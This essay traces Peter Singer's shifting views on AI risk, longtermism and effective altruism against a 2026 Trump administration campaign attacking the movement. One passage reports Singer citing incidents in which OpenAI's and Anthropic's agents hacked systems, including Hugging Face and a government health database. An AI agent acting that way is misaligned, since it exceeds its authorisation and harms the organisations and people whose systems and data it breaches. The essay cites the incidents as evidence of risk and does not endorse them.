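In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

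A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), it accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The complaint about hypothetical people is a cruder version of Singer's own worry. The other two are attacks on views he has defended for about fifty years, that a stranger abroad has as strong a claim on us as a neighbour and that the suffering of animals matters. If the movement had taken his advice in 2019 and made global poverty its public face, the memo's author could still have made those two complaints.

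The administration probably would have had less reason to attack it, though. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, the attempt was not working. They report that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

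Fear of extinction is therefore no longer confined to the small group that Singer's 2019 remarks might suggest. But the poll doesn't show that many people would join a movement to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues' respondents also thought the risk was substantial, but ranked healthcare and poverty far above it.

Other critics of the movement included Gyauch-Lewis, writing from the left, and Torres, whose warning Singer had cited in 2021. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous. In December, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), published on the website Townhall, continued the conservative attack.

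Singer answered the administration on 20 October in an essay about the movement's critics. He first wrote that GiveWell's donors had given $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, while the administration had cut foreign aid, which he blamed for hundreds of thousands of deaths. He then defended the work on AI. Effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and he thought events had proved them right. In recent weeks the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database, and that Anthropic's agents had also carried out hacks.

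Those incidents are good evidence that AI agents can act against people's wishes, but much weaker evidence that they could end humanity. Singer did not claim that they would, and wrote that he was "not an AI doomer", that AI could go well, and that people should also focus on its benefits. He mentioned the AI companies' call for a slower pace, but not signing any public statement on AI risk himself. Signing one would show that he took the danger seriously, but not that he ranked it above poverty.

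Singer also argued that effective altruists' concern about AI matched public opinion, since more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast it was developing. In 2019 he had expected few people to respond to work on extinction. The two claims are compatible because people can worry about the speed of AI for reasons other than extinction, such as losing their jobs.

### Has Singer changed his position?

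Singer has changed his mind about AI, at least in part. In 2019 he doubted that researchers could do much about the danger yet, and in 2023 he thought the movement focused too much on it. In 2026 he praised people for having worked on it before ChatGPT came out. He did not withdraw his 2023 judgment, and the praise is consistent with it, since a movement can be right about a danger and still devote too much to it. He was also defending effective altruists against a hostile government at the time, which was a poor occasion for listing their mistakes.

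Singer seems to have become slightly less sympathetic to the theory of longtermism. In 2014 and 2019 he treated uncertainty about whether possible people count as a reason to take extinction seriously, but in 2024 he gave uncertainty as a reason why it could be reasonable to focus on the present.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern partly different uncertainties. Doubt about how much possible people count might reduce the value of preventing extinction by nine-tenths, which makes little difference when there could be so many of them, but doubt about what our actions will achieve can remove that value altogether. If a project is as likely to raise the risk of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. De Lazari-Radek and Singer allowed for this in 2014, when they said their argument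 applied only if we had some understanding of what would reduce the risk. Much of what Singer has said since then is that we might not have this understanding for AI.

Singer also expressed doubt about the theory itself, not just how people apply it. He told Marchese that he could not compare the loss of future generations with present tragedies. He had been uncertain about population ethics since the 1970s, so a single interview is weak evidence that his view had changed. But the remark is further from the 2013 essay, which said that the loss of future generations would be the worst thing about extinction.

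According to Singer's website, reducing the risk of future catastrophes is one way of doing the most good, alongside helping people and animals, and his own focus has been on extreme poverty. In his October 2026 essay, he defends AI safety work as a way to make AI go well and stop it from wiping us out, without mentioning future generations. Those are good reasons even for someone who cares only about people alive today.
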